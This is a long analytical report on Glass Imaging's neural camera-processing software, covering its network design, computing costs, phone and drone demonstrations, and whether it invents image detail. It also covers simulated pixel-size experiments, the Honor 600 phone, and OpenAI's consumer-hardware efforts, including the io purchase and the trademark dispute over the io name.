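The network is fully convolutional. Each layer slides a small grid of weights across the picture and, at every position, multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. The same weights apply everywhere, so the network can handle a picture of any size. It receives the RAW data, with one value per pixel, and a description of the noise and exposure at each pixel. The description lets it smooth a dark picture more than a bright one. In PetaPixel's 2024 article *This is What Makes Glass Imaging’s Groundbreaking Photo Enhancing Tech Different*, Glass Imaging had already described adjusting its processing to the camera's ISO setting, or light sensitivity.

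A light front end does the demosaicing. About six residual blocks follow, each of which adds a correction to its input. Gates in the blocks control how strongly fine detail passes through. The network has 45 to 50 layers and 4.5 million parameters, the weights learned in training. It works with about 128 values at each position. The output has three colours at every pixel and the same resolution as the input.

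The published cost is about 0.9 trillion multiply-accumulates per megapixel, where one multiply-accumulate is a multiplication followed by an addition. A 12-megapixel picture therefore takes

12 × 0.9 trillion = 10.8 trillion multiply-accumulates.

The version that merges a burst needs 1.1 trillion operations per megapixel, or 13.2 trillion for the same 12-megapixel picture. Burstormer, a burst-merging network from other researchers, has fewer parameters but needs 15.5 trillion operations per megapixel, about fourteen times as many.

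If all 4.5 million weights were applied at every pixel, a megapixel would take 4.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, five times the published figure. Most of the layers therefore probably work on a coarser grid. Halving the number of positions in each direction cuts a layer's computation to a quarter.

Each output pixel depends on an area of the input roughly 150 to 200 pixels across. This area is comfortably wider than the PSF, so it includes all the pixels that a point's light reached, which the network needs to undo the blur at that point. The width also helps with colour. Attar said that the network can identify which pixels lie on the same thread and clean up their colour together, whereas ordinary noise reduction mixes a thread's colour with its surroundings and turns it grey. In a 12-megapixel picture, 200 pixels is about a twentieth of the width, which is too narrow for a face in a close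 portrait but easily wide enough for a distant face or a short word.

In 2023 Attar put the processing time for a 12-megapixel iPhone picture at about half a second, less than Apple's software took. Running the 2026 network that fast would require about 22 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. At that rate, a full 200-megapixel picture would take more than eight seconds. Bishop said the company wanted to process "12 or 50 or even 200 megapixels" in close to real time, which is therefore much more plausible for 12 megapixels than for the larger sizes. Zooming in shortens the processing time because the phone has to process only the part of the sensor it uses.

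### What the method took from earlier work

Other researchers had already replaced the chain of separate steps with a single calculation. Li and colleagues trace the idea to FlexISP, which Felix Heide and others published in 2014. It treated several of the camera's tasks as a single problem of reconstructing the scene from the recorded data. In 2016 Michaël Gharbi and colleagues showed that a network doing demosaicing and noise reduction together was substantially better than separate steps. DeepISP (2019) and PyNET (2020) then used a network for the whole path from RAW data to finished picture.

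By then, phones had been merging bursts of photos for years with software such as Google's HDR+. Researchers had also corrected measured blur before. In 2011 Christian Schuler and colleagues corrected lens aberrations that varied across the picture, and Bishop had done something similar for his light-field camera.

Unlike earlier systems, GlassAI uses one network to do all of this for one known camera. Li and colleagues say that DeepISP, PyNET and similar networks aimed to produce good pictures in general, not to correct the flaws of a particular lens. Earlier lens correction methods either ran as a separate step or used one network for many lenses.

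A single network that worked for many lenses would have a commercial advantage, because each new camera wouldn't have to go through a lab. *Towards Blind Lens Aberration Correction via Large LensLib Pre-training* (2025) trains such a network on a large library of simulated lenses. In the paper's tests, a general restoration network with no optical training handled the mild aberrations of high-end lenses but struggled with severe ones. That result supports Glass Imaging's view that a network has to learn about lens blur, but it doesn't settle whether the network has to learn the blur of one specific lens. If training on a library turns out to be good enough, the company's labs will be worth less.

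### Demonstrations on phones and a drone

Glass Imaging's November 2023 pictures came from the telephoto camera of the iPhone 15 Pro Max, which has an F/2.8 lens equivalent to 120 mm on a full-frame camera. The company compared them with Apple's finished pictures from the same phone, which kept the hardware equal. GlassAI's pictures showed more detail and stronger colour in small objects. But the company chose the scenes, and the differences may partly reflect Apple's preference for a smoother picture rather than its ability to recover detail.

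In 2024, DXOMARK ran a more independent test, using a Motorola Edge 40 Pro with software supplied by Glass Imaging. The phone's telephoto score rose by 50 points, according to PetaPixel's *Google Ventures Backs Company Making Smartphones as Good as ‘Real’ Cameras*. The score almost doubled, so it must have started at a little over 50. The increase put the phone among the top 15 in DXOMARK's database for telephoto pictures, ahead of the iPhone 15 Pro Max.

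The phone had a lot of room to improve. In its review of the standard model, DXOMARK named zoom as the weakest area and called pictures at 100 mm and beyond "pretty much unusable". DXOMARK's zoom test uses more than 400 pictures, some of charts in a lab and some of ordinary scenes that experts judge by eye, so a gain of 50 points can't come from a few lucky examples. The gain is less informative about cameras with very small pixels. The Motorola's telephoto camera has 12 megapixels, a pixel pitch of 1.22 µm and an F/1.6 lens, which makes the diffraction disc less than two pixels wide, compared with more than six in the 200-megapixel telephoto cameras with F/2.6 lenses.

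PetaPixel's journalists visited the company the same year to see pictures that nobody had prepared in advance. The company flew a DJI drone outside its office, took a photo and ran the RAW file through GlassAI. PetaPixel called the recovered detail "downright astounding" and judged that everything from the wrinkles on faces to the bumps on the roof was real. The journalists had some basis for this judgment because they had been at the scene, but they had no close-up pictures to check against and wrote only that the software did not appear to be generating new pixels.

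In October 2024, GlassAI ran live on stage at Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit in Hawaii, on a test phone with the new Snapdragon 8 Elite chip. PetaPixel's *Glass Imaging’s Incredible AI Tech Transforms Smartphone Image Quality* reports that the phone captured and processed a burst of RAW frames, producing clearly better pictures than an iPhone 16 Pro Max. The two phones had different lenses and sensors, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the software. The demonstration is better evidence that the network could run on a chip about to go on sale.

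GlassAI worked alongside Qualcomm's conventional ISP in that demonstration. This may be why another company, Visionary.ai, could later claim to have the first complete image processor that runs on an NPU with no hardware ISP, as PetaPixel's *A Look at the ‘World’s First’ Full AI-Based Image Signal Processor* (2026) reports.

### Does GlassAI invent detail?

Glass Imaging has said from the start that its software recovers detail and does not make it up. Bishop said after the Snapdragon demonstration that the pictures had "no hallucinatory effects", and PetaPixel's *Glass Imaging Raises $20 Million Funding Round to Expand AI Imaging Tech* (2025) described them as free from digital hallucinations. Attar was more careful when speaking to CXOTalk. He called the matter a grey area, said every colour camera makes up information at the level of single pixels, and said the company aimed to be as little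 generative as possible.

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines invented detail as content that the restoration adds or greatly strengthens, that looks meaningful, and that the measurement does not justify as faithful to the scene. For example, a restoration invents detail if it turns a blurred 8 on a number plate into a crisp B, but not if it leaves the 8 blurred.

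On that definition, no restoration method can guarantee both that it recovers everything and that it invents nothing. A wall of fine stripes that the lens has blurred into an even grey gives the same RAW data as a plain grey wall, apart from noise, so the network has to produce the same output for both. If it draws stripes, it invents them on the plain wall, but if it draws plain grey, it loses the real ones. Any tendency towards one or the other comes from its training pictures.

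Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues turn this into a theorem in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026). They consider all the realistic scenes that could have produced a given measurement and find the two that differ most. If those two differ by 40 brightness levels, any single answer must be wrong by at least 20 for one of them. They prove that a method will sometimes add false details of nearly that size if its pictures always look realistic, always agree with the data and vary little for a given measurement. Better training can't remove this limit, but better data can, for instance from a sharper lens. Their experiments used brain scans, satellite images and handwritten digits, but the argument applies to phone cameras too.

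A network can avoid the theorem's conclusion because its pictures don't have to look realistic. It can return a soft patch that no real scene would contain, depending on how the training program scores mistakes. Suppose half the scenes that fit the data have a value of 60 at some pixel and the other half have 140. If the program penalises the squared error, the best answer is 100, which always gives a penalty of 40² = 1,600. Answering 60 would give a penalty of 0 half the time and 80² = 6,400 the other half, or 3,200 on average. A network trained this way therefore learns to blur what it can't determine.

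Developers often dislike that softness, so they add a score for how natural the picture looks, sometimes using a second network that tries to tell restored pictures from real photographs. An answer of 100 now scores poorly, and the network does better by choosing 60 or 140, even though it will be wrong half the time. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Samsung and the University of Toronto, attributes false content in camera pictures to this kind of training. In its examples, an R on a number plate became an A, a face changed its gaze and teeth, and a QR code stopped working after a network brightened it. None of these pictures came from GlassAI, but the risk is highest in zoomed and dark pictures, which are also where phone makers most want help.

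Bishop's reply was that a lens scrambles information more than it destroys it, and that GlassAI uses the measured blur to unscramble it. An upscaling program that starts from a finished picture has no measurement of the lens's blur and lacks the data that the phone's processing discarded, so it has to fill in plausible detail. GlassAI's RAW data and measured blur both rule out many scenes that would otherwise be possible, and a burst rules out more. More than one scene still remains possible, particularly for detail close to the limit of what the lens can resolve.

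In their reply, Li and colleagues say that they train the network not to add features beyond the signal it can detect. In their tests with a single dark frame, it gave a smoother picture with less detail, which is consistent with that aim. How the network's output is scored during training is the most important design choice for whether it invents detail, but they describe the scoring only as "standard supervised image-restoration objectives". This could mean squared error alone or could include a score for natural appearance.

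Two pictures from the CXOTalk interview support the company's account, though the company picked them. One showed a towel on a distant balcony, which the interviewer said looked like plastic. Bishop agreed that the zoom had gone beyond what the sensor could record. The data contained no texture, so the network had sharpened the towel's edges and left its surface smooth. The other showed small lettering on a faraway box, processed from the same RAW files by Apple's software and by GlassAI. Apple's version had false strokes that Attar estimated were four to ten pixels long, while GlassAI's was smudged but had errors of only one or two pixels.

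### A test that could settle it

Glass Imaging could check a finished GlassAI picture with what it already has, by applying the camera's measured blur and colour filters to the picture and comparing the result with the RAW data. This would reveal any detail that contradicts the data. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) points out that such checks can't catch false detail that fits the data. Catching that requires knowing what was really in the scene.

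Attar described an obvious way to find out, which is to photograph a business card on a wall from far away and then walk up to it. Scoring the results needs care, because Kim and colleagues found that common measures of picture quality, including LPIPS, rated pictures with false structures above slightly blurred but correct ones. They studied brain scans and industrial parts, using networks that were more generative than GlassAI appears to be. Human judges were also unreliable: when two experts marked the false regions in 50 images, their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

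Text is easier to score because a letter is either right or wrong. *GLYPH-SR* (2025) reports that an upscaling program called DiffBIR got excellent marks for picture quality on photographs of signs, but only 38.73 out of 100 for readable, correct text. According to *TGSR* (2026), ordinary measures miss these errors because a wrong word differs from the right one in only a small fraction of the pixels. Its preferred measure is precision, or what share of the text a program reads in the picture is correct.

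A convincing test of GlassAI would use random letters and digits, so that knowing common words wouldn't help. An independent lab would photograph them from increasing distances and process the same RAW bursts with GlassAI, with the phone's own software and with plain deconvolution. It would count how many characters a reader gets right, gets wrong or can't make out. No such test is known. The closest is a text chart in the simulation by Li and colleagues, who report that the letters were legible but don't count the errors.

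Suppose one method leaves 60 of 100 characters readable, 57 of them correct, while another leaves 95 readable, 76 of them correct. The second recovers more of the text and would probably look better to most people, but it gets 19 characters wrong instead of 3. The change with distance would be even more informative. As the card gets further away, GlassAI's letters should blur if it only recovers what the camera captured, but they will stay sharp and start to be wrong if it guesses.

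## Smaller pixels and a first phone, January to June 2026

Glass Imaging published its most detailed evidence in June 2026. Li and colleagues, seven employees including both founders, tested whether phone makers would benefit from shrinking telephoto pixels further. Pixel pitch had already fallen from 1.0 µm in the iPhone 7 Plus to 0.5 µm in the Oppo Find X9 Pro. By June, the company had announced a video version of its software, and a phone with GlassAI was on sale.

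### Five simulated cameras

Manufacturers keep their lens designs secret, so Li and colleagues simulated a telephoto camera. They started with a wavefront, a map of how far the light leaving a lens departs from the shape that would focus it to a point. They based the map on measurements of real phone cameras, then adjusted it by hand to resemble a modern folded telephoto lens. They used it to calculate the blur at 51 wavelengths between violet and red.

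The program simulated a wider opening by using more of the same map, including the outer parts, where the departures are largest. It gave the sensor a colour filter array with four-by-four blocks. It also imitated the tiny lenses on many phone sensors, each of which covers four pixels and sends slightly different light to each one.

The five cameras had pixel pitches from 0.75 down to 0.35 µm. The lens aperture widened from F/3.55 to F/1.66 as the pixels shrank, which kept the F-number divided by the pitch at about 4.7 and the diffraction disc about 6.3 pixels wide. Each pixel also received the same amount of light, because the area of the aperture grew 4.6 times while the area of a pixel shrank to 22%. The cameras therefore differed only in aberration and the fineness of the pixel grid. The sensor size and focal length stayed the same, so the camera with the smallest pixels had 4.6 times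 as many as the one with the largest.

Li and colleagues trained a separate network with the same structure for each camera and tested each one on 159 pictures it had not seen. The main tests used bright light, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels, so the noise in a pixel was about 1.8% of its signal.

### Did conventional processing stall?

The table gives MTF50 in cycles per millimetre, where higher is better. The vertical and horizontal figures differ because a folded lens has different aberrations in the two directions. For LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), lower is better. This metric passes the finished picture and the perfect one through a neural network trained on photographs and measures how far apart the network's internal values are.

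| Pitch (µm) | F-number | MTF50 vertical, conventional | MTF50 vertical, network | MTF50 horizontal, conventional | MTF50 horizontal, network | LPIPS, conventional | LPIPS, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.55 | 159 | 477 | 163 | 482 | 0.356 | 0.244 |
| 0.65 | 3.07 | 162 | 547 | 177 | 527 | 0.345 | 0.223 |
| 0.55 | 2.60 | 175 | 633 | 191 | 552 | 0.347 | 0.204 |
| 0.45 | 2.13 | 196 | 669 | 210 | 553 | 0.349 | 0.183 |
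| 0.35 | 1.66 | 248 | 745 | 244 | 603 | 0.321 | 0.151 |

The network produced much sharper pictures than the conventional ISP at every pixel size, but the company's claim about the benefit of shrinking the pixels is weaker. Shivansh Rao, who co-wrote the paper, told PetaPixel that the network's MTF50 improved by over 50% as pixels shrank from 0.75 to 0.35 µm, while a conventional ISP "largely stalled". Vertical MTF50 did rise 56% with the network, from 477 to 745, but it also rose 56% with the conventional ISP, from 159 to 248. Horizontal MTF50 rose 25% with the network and 50% with the conventional ISP.

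The gap between the network and the conventional method grew in absolute terms, from about 320 to 500 cycles per millimetre vertically and from about 320 to 360 horizontally. But zoom depends on the percentage gain. With either method, a camera that records 56% more detail per millimetre can magnify the picture 1.56 times as far at the same sharpness. Vertically, the network's figure was three times the conventional one at both ends of the range, with a peak of 3.6 times at 0.55 µm. Horizontally, the ratio fell from 3.0 to 2.5.

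Rao's description fits some of the data better than the rest. As pixels shrank from 0.75 to 0.55 µm, roughly the range that phones have already covered, vertical MTF50 rose by 33% with the network and only 10% without it. But horizontal MTF50 rose by 14% with the network and 17% without it. The clearest stall in the table occurred with the network, when horizontal MTF50 went from 552 to 553 between 0.55 and 0.45 µm.

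LPIPS gives the claim more support. The conventional score hardly changed between 0.65 and 0.45 µm and ended 10% lower than it began, while the network's score fell by 38%. However, Li and colleagues compared each picture with a perfect version on the same pixel grid. A finer grid makes the perfect version more detailed, so a flat score can mean that the pictures improved about as fast as the standard they were compared with.

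### How much sharper, and compared with what?

At F/3.55, diffraction removes all contrast from green stripes finer than

1 ÷ (0.00055 mm × 3.55) ≈ 512 cycles per millimetre.

The network reached an MTF50 of 477 to 482 there, more than 90% of the limit. At F/1.66 the limit is about 1,095, and the network reached 55% of it horizontally and 68% vertically. The wide lens let through a lot of fine detail that the network didn't restore to half contrast, so aberration still reduced sharpness even though the network was trained to correct it.

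The result at F/3.55 looks almost too good, and the test pattern probably helped. At 477 cycles per millimetre, even a perfect lens would leave only about 2% of the contrast in green stripes and about 13% in blue ones. The network had to bring this back to 50%. Li and colleagues measured MTF with regular stripes. The network can use an area 150 pixels wide to compute each output pixel, and that area holds more than fifty repeats of the pattern, so it can average the noise over all of them. A single hair or the corner of a letter doesn't repeat like this, so these MTF50 figures may overstate how well GlassAI restores ordinary detail.

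In the finest detail, contrast falls off more steeply in the network's output than in the plain demosaiced picture. Li and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile because the network greatly increases contrast in medium detail and suppresses moiré.

The conventional chain was also a weak baseline. It used bilinear demosaicing, which fills in each missing colour by averaging the nearest pixels that recorded it, followed by noise reduction and light sharpening. It had no step for removing lens blur. Its vertical MTF50 works out to one cycle per 8.4 pixels at 0.75 µm and one per 11.5 pixels at 0.35 µm. The colour filter pattern repeats every eight pixels, so plain averaging across the colour blocks may account for much of the softness. A chart of Latin and East Asian text was essentially unreadable at all five pixel sizes, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the demosaicing.

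A stronger comparison would have used a demosaicing method designed for these blocks, followed by deconvolution. Li and colleagues had already calculated the exact blur that deconvolution needs. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell how much of the threefold advantage comes from correcting the lens and how much from handling the colour pattern better.

### Smaller pixels behind the same lens

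In an appendix, Li and colleagues shrank the pixels but kept the lens at F/2.6. The conventional chain's LPIPS was about the same at the smallest pixel size as at the largest. The network's LPIPS kept improving, from 0.249 at 0.75 µm to 0.168 at 0.35 µm, compared with 0.151 when the lens was widened too.

The 0.55 µm camera has an F/2.6 lens in both series, and the network scored 0.204 in one and 0.202 in the other, so differences of that size probably mean little. The wider lens therefore did help at 0.35 µm, but most of the gain came without it. This fits poorly with the paper's advice that wide openings are "essential" for small pixels because diffraction would otherwise make the extra pixels unproductive. The advice suits the conventional chain better than the network. This series has no MTF50 figures, so the wider lens may have helped more with fine stripes than the LPIPS scores indicate.

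Widening the lens is also the hard part for a phone maker. Li and colleagues argue that the phone's shape would not have to change, since the focal length stays the same. But the opening would have to be wider. In the telephoto camera of the Honor Magic8 Pro, which has an actual focal length of about 22 mm (equivalent to 85 mm on a full-frame camera), it would grow from about 9 mm at F/2.6 to about 14 mm at F/1.66. A round lens that wide would be hard to lay on its side in a phone 8 mm thick, even under a raised camera housing. Glass Imaging intended the oval opening of its anamorphic lens to solve this problem, but the simulation used a round one.

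### Ten frames in dim light

The low-light test used only the camera with the smallest pixels and the widest lens. Each frame had a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, roughly that of a photo taken in a dark room or at twilight. At that level the noise is about 18% of the signal, as if each pixel had caught about 32 photons. Li and colleagues processed single frames and bursts of ten, and added two outside burst-merging networks, Burstormer and BurstM.

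| Method | Frames | MTF50 horizontal | MTF50 vertical | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1 | 206 | 199 | 0.482 |
| Conventional | 10 | 193 | 198 | 0.414 |
| Glass Imaging's network | 1 | 509 | 655 | 0.225 |
| Glass Imaging's network | 10 | 621 | 688 | 0.171 |
| Burstormer, adapted | 10 | 275 | 285 | 0.368 |
| BurstM, adapted | 10 | 241 | 254 | 0.374 |

Averaging ten frames cuts the noise to about a third, yet the conventional chain's MTF50 did not rise. Li and colleagues conclude that blur was limiting it, and the numbers support that conclusion. Averaging can't remove blur, but it allows stronger sharpening because there is less noise to amplify. The conventional chain apparently kept its light sharpening.

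With a single dim frame, Glass Imaging's network kept 84 to 88% of its bright-light MTF50 despite ten times as much noise. Its LPIPS, measured on ordinary pictures, worsened more, rising from 0.151 to 0.225, about the level of the 0.65 µm camera in bright light. This difference is another sign that tests with regular stripes overstate the network's performance.

With ten dim frames, the network recovered most of its bright-light performance. Its horizontal MTF50 was 621, slightly higher than the 603 it reached with one bright frame, although ten averaged dim frames are still about three times as noisy. Small shifts between frames may have added detail, as they do in Google's Super Res Zoom. Li and colleagues left the effects of motion and burst length to later work, so the test is weak evidence of how well the network would photograph a running child.

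The comparison with Burstormer and BurstM was meant to show the value of training for one camera. Both networks had been trained on images from sensors with the ordinary Bayer pattern, and without changes they did about as badly as the conventional chain. Li and colleagues then gave each one a small front end to translate the new pattern and trained only that front end, using their own pairs. Burstormer's LPIPS improved from 0.645 to 0.368, and BurstM's from 0.437 to 0.374.

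BurstM has three times as many parameters as Glass Imaging's network, so size alone doesn't explain the result. But nobody had trained the frozen parts of either rival network to undo this lens's blur. Li and colleagues attribute their lead to training for the specific camera. They may well be right, but the test doesn't isolate that effect. To isolate it, they would have to retrain the rivals completely on the same pairs. Better still, they could train their own network on a mixture of many lenses and test it on this one. That would give direct evidence of whether Glass Imaging's customers need a separate network for each camera.

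### From the simulator to a real camera

The same program made the training and test pictures, so the network was tested on exactly the blur and noise it was trained on. Researchers who reconstruct images from measurements call this an "inverse crime", because it hides every error in the model of the camera. A real camera always differs slightly from its model, and phones differ from one another, but the experiment includes neither difference. Both could hurt the results most at F/1.66, where there is the most blur to remove and a slightly wrong correction leaves visible traces.

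Some of the other simplifications favour small pixels. Li and colleagues did not model light leaking from one pixel into the next, a serious omission for a pixel 0.35 µm wide, which is narrower than the wavelength of green light. They assumed that small pixels convert light to charge as efficiently as large ones. They also gave all five cameras the same bright-light noise, although they note elsewhere that a small pixel can't reach as high a signal-to-noise ratio because it holds less charge.

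Li and colleagues, however, used the same wavefront throughout, a simplification they call "somewhat pessimistic" for smaller pixels. A lens designed for F/1.66 would have less aberration than an F/3.55 design that has simply been opened up. It would probably raise the figures for both methods, and Li and colleagues estimate that it would narrow the gap modestly.

The paper also recommends simpler and thinner lenses, arguing that the network can correct the remaining flaws, but it doesn't test such a lens. The experiment does make a good case that a network trained on a known blur can get far more out of small pixels than averaging and light sharpening can. Tests with real cameras are needed to show how much of that gain remains in a phone.

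### RAW video on a phone chip

In its press release of 26 January 2026, Glass Imaging called its RAW video software "production-ready". The company had shown it running at 4K resolution and 30 frames per second on a Qualcomm test phone with the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip. The software's neural network takes RAW data from a sensor with two-by-two colour blocks and bypasses the chip's ordinary image signal processor, which had worked alongside GlassAI in the 2024 demonstration.

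Video leaves very little time for each picture. A 4K frame has 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, or 8.3 million, so the phone has to process about 249 million pixels per second and finish each frame in 33 milliseconds. With the network from the June paper, at 0.9 trillion multiply-accumulates per megapixel, that would take

249 × 0.9 trillion ≈ 224 trillion multiply-accumulates per second,

ten times the rate needed for a 12-megapixel photo in half a second. The video network is therefore probably much smaller than the one in the paper. If the chip could sustain only the rate for photos, the network would have to make do with a tenth of the computation per pixel. The results for still pictures can't simply be carried over to video.

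Moving the data is also a problem. With 128 values at each position, one layer working at full resolution would produce more than a billion values per frame, and there are dozens of layers. Rao said in the Glass Imaging release that the team had to rethink how data flows across the chip. He also said the software runs without excessive battery drain, but the company gave no power figures.

One of the company's clips shows the same scene from a camera with 2x optical zoom, with and without GlassAI, and from a camera with 3x optical zoom. The company says the 2x camera with GlassAI recovers more detail than the 3x one. If that held across scenes, a phone maker could use a lens with two thirds of the focal length, which would save a good deal of space. The result depends on the two cameras' lenses, sensors and processing, which the company did not specify.

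Bishop also promised better consistency from frame to frame. According to the release, the software processes video one frame at a time. If noise causes the network to render a brick wall slightly differently in each frame, the wall will shimmer, even though each frame looks fine on its own. The company offered a handheld clip as evidence of steadiness but no measurements.

### Zoom without a telephoto lens

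The Honor 600, a mid-priced phone from the Chinese manufacturer Honor, went on sale in Malaysia on 30 April 2026 and in Britain a week later. It has no telephoto camera, so it zooms by cropping the picture from its 200-megapixel main camera. Glass Imaging told PetaPixel that GlassAI processes the cropped picture.

The main camera has 0.56 µm pixels, which it normally combines in groups of 16 to produce a 12.5-megapixel photo. At 2x zoom, the phone uses the middle quarter of the sensor, which has 50 million pixels, and can still combine them in groups of four. At 4x, it uses only a sixteenth of the sensor, with 12.5 million pixels, so each pixel in the photo corresponds to one on the sensor. Beyond 4x, software must enlarge the picture. The crop has 2 million pixels at 10x and only about 220,000 at the maximum zoom of 30x.

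This explains the "4x lossless zoom" in *AI without the hype*, a promotional article in Khaleej Times. A 4x crop has enough pixels for a normal photo, but those pixels are blurred and noisy. The lens is F/1.9, so diffraction alone spreads each point over a disc about 4.6 pixels wide, and each pixel receives only a sixteenth as much light as a binned one. GlassAI should help most here if it works as the company says. The June experiment is only a rough guide to what to expect, because it simulated a telephoto lens and its 0.55 µm camera had a narrower aperture.

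The phone also shows that GlassAI can run on phones other than the most expensive ones. Its chip, the Snapdragon 7 Gen 4, is mid-range. Schmidt's *200 MPix camera, 7,000 mAh battery and 8,000 nits* reports a score of 633 in a benchmark for low-precision neural networks, against 9,392 for Google's Pixel 10a. The benchmark may not have used the chip's NPU at all, since the Honor's scores at two higher levels of precision were nearly identical, 273 and 275, while the Pixel's rose thirteenfold from one to the other. In any case, a phone can take a few seconds to finish a zoomed photo in the background, which it can't do with video.

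### What reviewers found

Independent reviewers mostly liked the zoom up to about 4x, the limit of the sensor's resolution. Schmidt called it usable up to that point but no substitute for optical zoom. BGR's *Honor 600 Review* reported sharp pictures up to 4x or 5x in decent light, but a significant drop in quality after 3x or 4x in low light. TechRadar's *‘An impressive phone that punches above its price’* praised the crisp railings and stonework in a 4x photo of a building in Bath.

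Reviewers were less impressed by the zoom. Expert Reviews called it "fairly rudimentary", advised against going much past 10x, and described pictures near 30x as smudgy and pixellated. Notebookcheck's review digest, *Honor 600*, quotes GSMArena, which praised the main camera by day and night but expected Honor to lose some sales because the phone has no telephoto lens.

The more expensive Honor 600 Pro has a 50-megapixel telephoto camera with 3.5x optical zoom, so its long-range pictures are no evidence of what GlassAI does with a cropped main camera, though they do show what a telephoto lens adds. Notebookcheck found the Pro's telephoto pictures clean at 7x but noticeably worse above 10x. Amateur Photographer noticed artificial sharpening and a watercolour effect from 20x. Johannsen (2026), in *Honor 600 Pro tested*, complained that the phone's AI processing did not help at all in night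 pictures. Attar spoke of GlassAI in "the 600 series", which could include the Pro, but he was promoting the standard model's zoom function.

Even on the standard model, GlassAI is only one of several programs that may have shaped a picture. In its launch announcement, Honor (2026) advertised "E2E AI Remosaic", "AI Super Zoom 2.0" and enhancement in the cloud, without naming Glass Imaging. Remosaicing rearranges the blocks of colour into an ordinary Bayer pattern, which GlassAI also does, so "E2E AI Remosaic" could be Honor's name for some of Glass Imaging's work, though nothing confirms that. The superzoom seems to do more than restore what the lens captured. The TechRadar reviewer found that at 8x to 12x it straightened wobbly lines and enhanced blurry textures, possibly by adding detail that the lens hadn't captured.

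According to Expert Reviews, the Honor 600 has the same cameras as the previous year's Honor 400. Photographs of the same sign taken at 4x with both phones would show the combined effect of the newer image processing and the different processor.

Tadi Channel, an enthusiast's page on Telegram, made a different comparison, between lettering photographed with the Honor 600's main camera and with the Pro's telephoto lens. The pair is meant to show that the letters were straight, which implies that the cheaper Honor 600 bent them. The channel's author blames Honor's own enhancement step at 4x, similar to RAISR, a Google method that enlarges pictures with learned filters, and says that Honor's photos are therefore a poor guide to Glass Imaging's software. This is an anonymous opinion about a single pair of pictures, but GlassAI needs this kind of check. To find out which software bent the letters,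 someone would have to run the same RAW data through GlassAI alone.

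## OpenAI's consumer devices, May 2025 to December 2026

While Glass Imaging was selling its software to phone makers, OpenAI was building a hardware division. On 21 May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would buy io Products, a startup co-founded the year before by Jony Ive, the designer of the iPhone. The all-stock deal valued io at about $6.5 billion. OpenAI already owned 23% of the company, so it issued about $5 billion in new shares for the rest.

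That price works out to almost $120 million for each of io's roughly 55 staff. The company had nothing on sale, so OpenAI was mostly paying for the team, its designs and Ive's help. According to Forlini and Herrera (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*, Ive leads the project from outside through his design firm, LoveFrom. He did not become an employee. LoveFrom provides the design services and sets the look of the devices.

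OpenAI's chief hardware officer is Tang Tan, a former Apple vice-president. The io team became OpenAI's hardware group, which had more than 400 employees by July 2026 and still worked in io's old building, across San Francisco from OpenAI's headquarters. Forlini and Herrera warn that dividing the work between a design firm and a hardware group could lead to clashing ideas and slow progress. LoveFrom also has other clients, and its best-known project outside OpenAI is Ferrari's first electric car, which got mixed reviews in May 2026.

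### An earlier investment in a webcam maker

OpenAI had invested in a camera company before it bought io. On 7 August 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's startup fund was leading a $60 million round for Opal, a San Francisco company known for expensive webcams. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly leads $60M round for webcam startup Opal* (2024) describes Opal's main product as a $149 webcam about 3 cm square that weighs about as much as an AA battery.

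OpenAI invested in Opal shortly before it announced the io purchase. In June 2026, WIRED's *Flush With Cash From OpenAI, Opal Is Making an AI-Powered Audio Gadget* reported that the deal had closed in the first quarter of 2025. That date is consistent with The Information's earlier report, which described a round that was still coming together.

The amounts are harder to reconcile, since WIRED put the round at $40 million. The round may have shrunk, or $40 million may have been OpenAI's share of it. WIRED's figure is probably the better estimate of what OpenAI paid, because WIRED reported it after the deal closed.

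WIRED's account suggests that the investment in Opal came from interest in an audio product rather than in cameras. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an early customer for Opal's first webcam. In 2022 his team visited the company to ask whether Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, could run on the cameras and provide live subtitles for video calls. At the end of the visit, they showed Opal a preview of ChatGPT. Opal soon turned itself into a research lab, where it developed the audio product that later persuaded Altman to invest.

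Opal now plans to stop selling webcams. OpenAI is its largest shareholder but has no rights to its designs or other intellectual property, according to WIRED's anonymous source. The stake therefore gave OpenAI no camera technology for its own devices. Opal has also talked to Anthropic and xAI about putting their models in its audio product, which the source expected to launch by about October 2026.

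### The dispute over the name

OpenAI lost the io name soon after buying the company. iyO, an audio device startup, sued for trademark infringement because the two names sound the same. In June 2025 Judge Trina Thompson temporarily barred OpenAI from using "io".

In February 2026, OpenAI told the court that it had decided to drop the "io" name and asked to postpone an April hearing until January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026). Judge Thompson refused. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning ‘Io’ Name* (2026) reports that OpenAI had waited more than six months after the purchase to ask. At the April hearing, she questioned whether OpenAI's promise to drop the name was sincere, since the requested date was only about a month before the company might launch a device. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s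 ‘io’ Move Is ‘Red Flag’ in Trademark Suit, Judge Says* (2026) quotes her calling the request "a red flag".

There is no sign that the dispute changed the devices, but it made OpenAI disclose part of its schedule. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026), OpenAI said in the February filing that the first device would not reach customers before the end of February 2027, and that it had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials for the device.

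This was later than OpenAI had hoped. The video announcing the io purchase promised a first look at the work in 2026, and MacRumors says OpenAI originally aimed to ship a device that year too. Windows Central's *Jony Ive and Sam Altman confirm OpenAI finally has a prototype* mentions an earlier report of a delay beyond 2026, caused by problems with privacy, computing power and the device's personality. Altman had also said that OpenAI was struggling to find enough computing power for ChatGPT itself, which made a device harder to develop.

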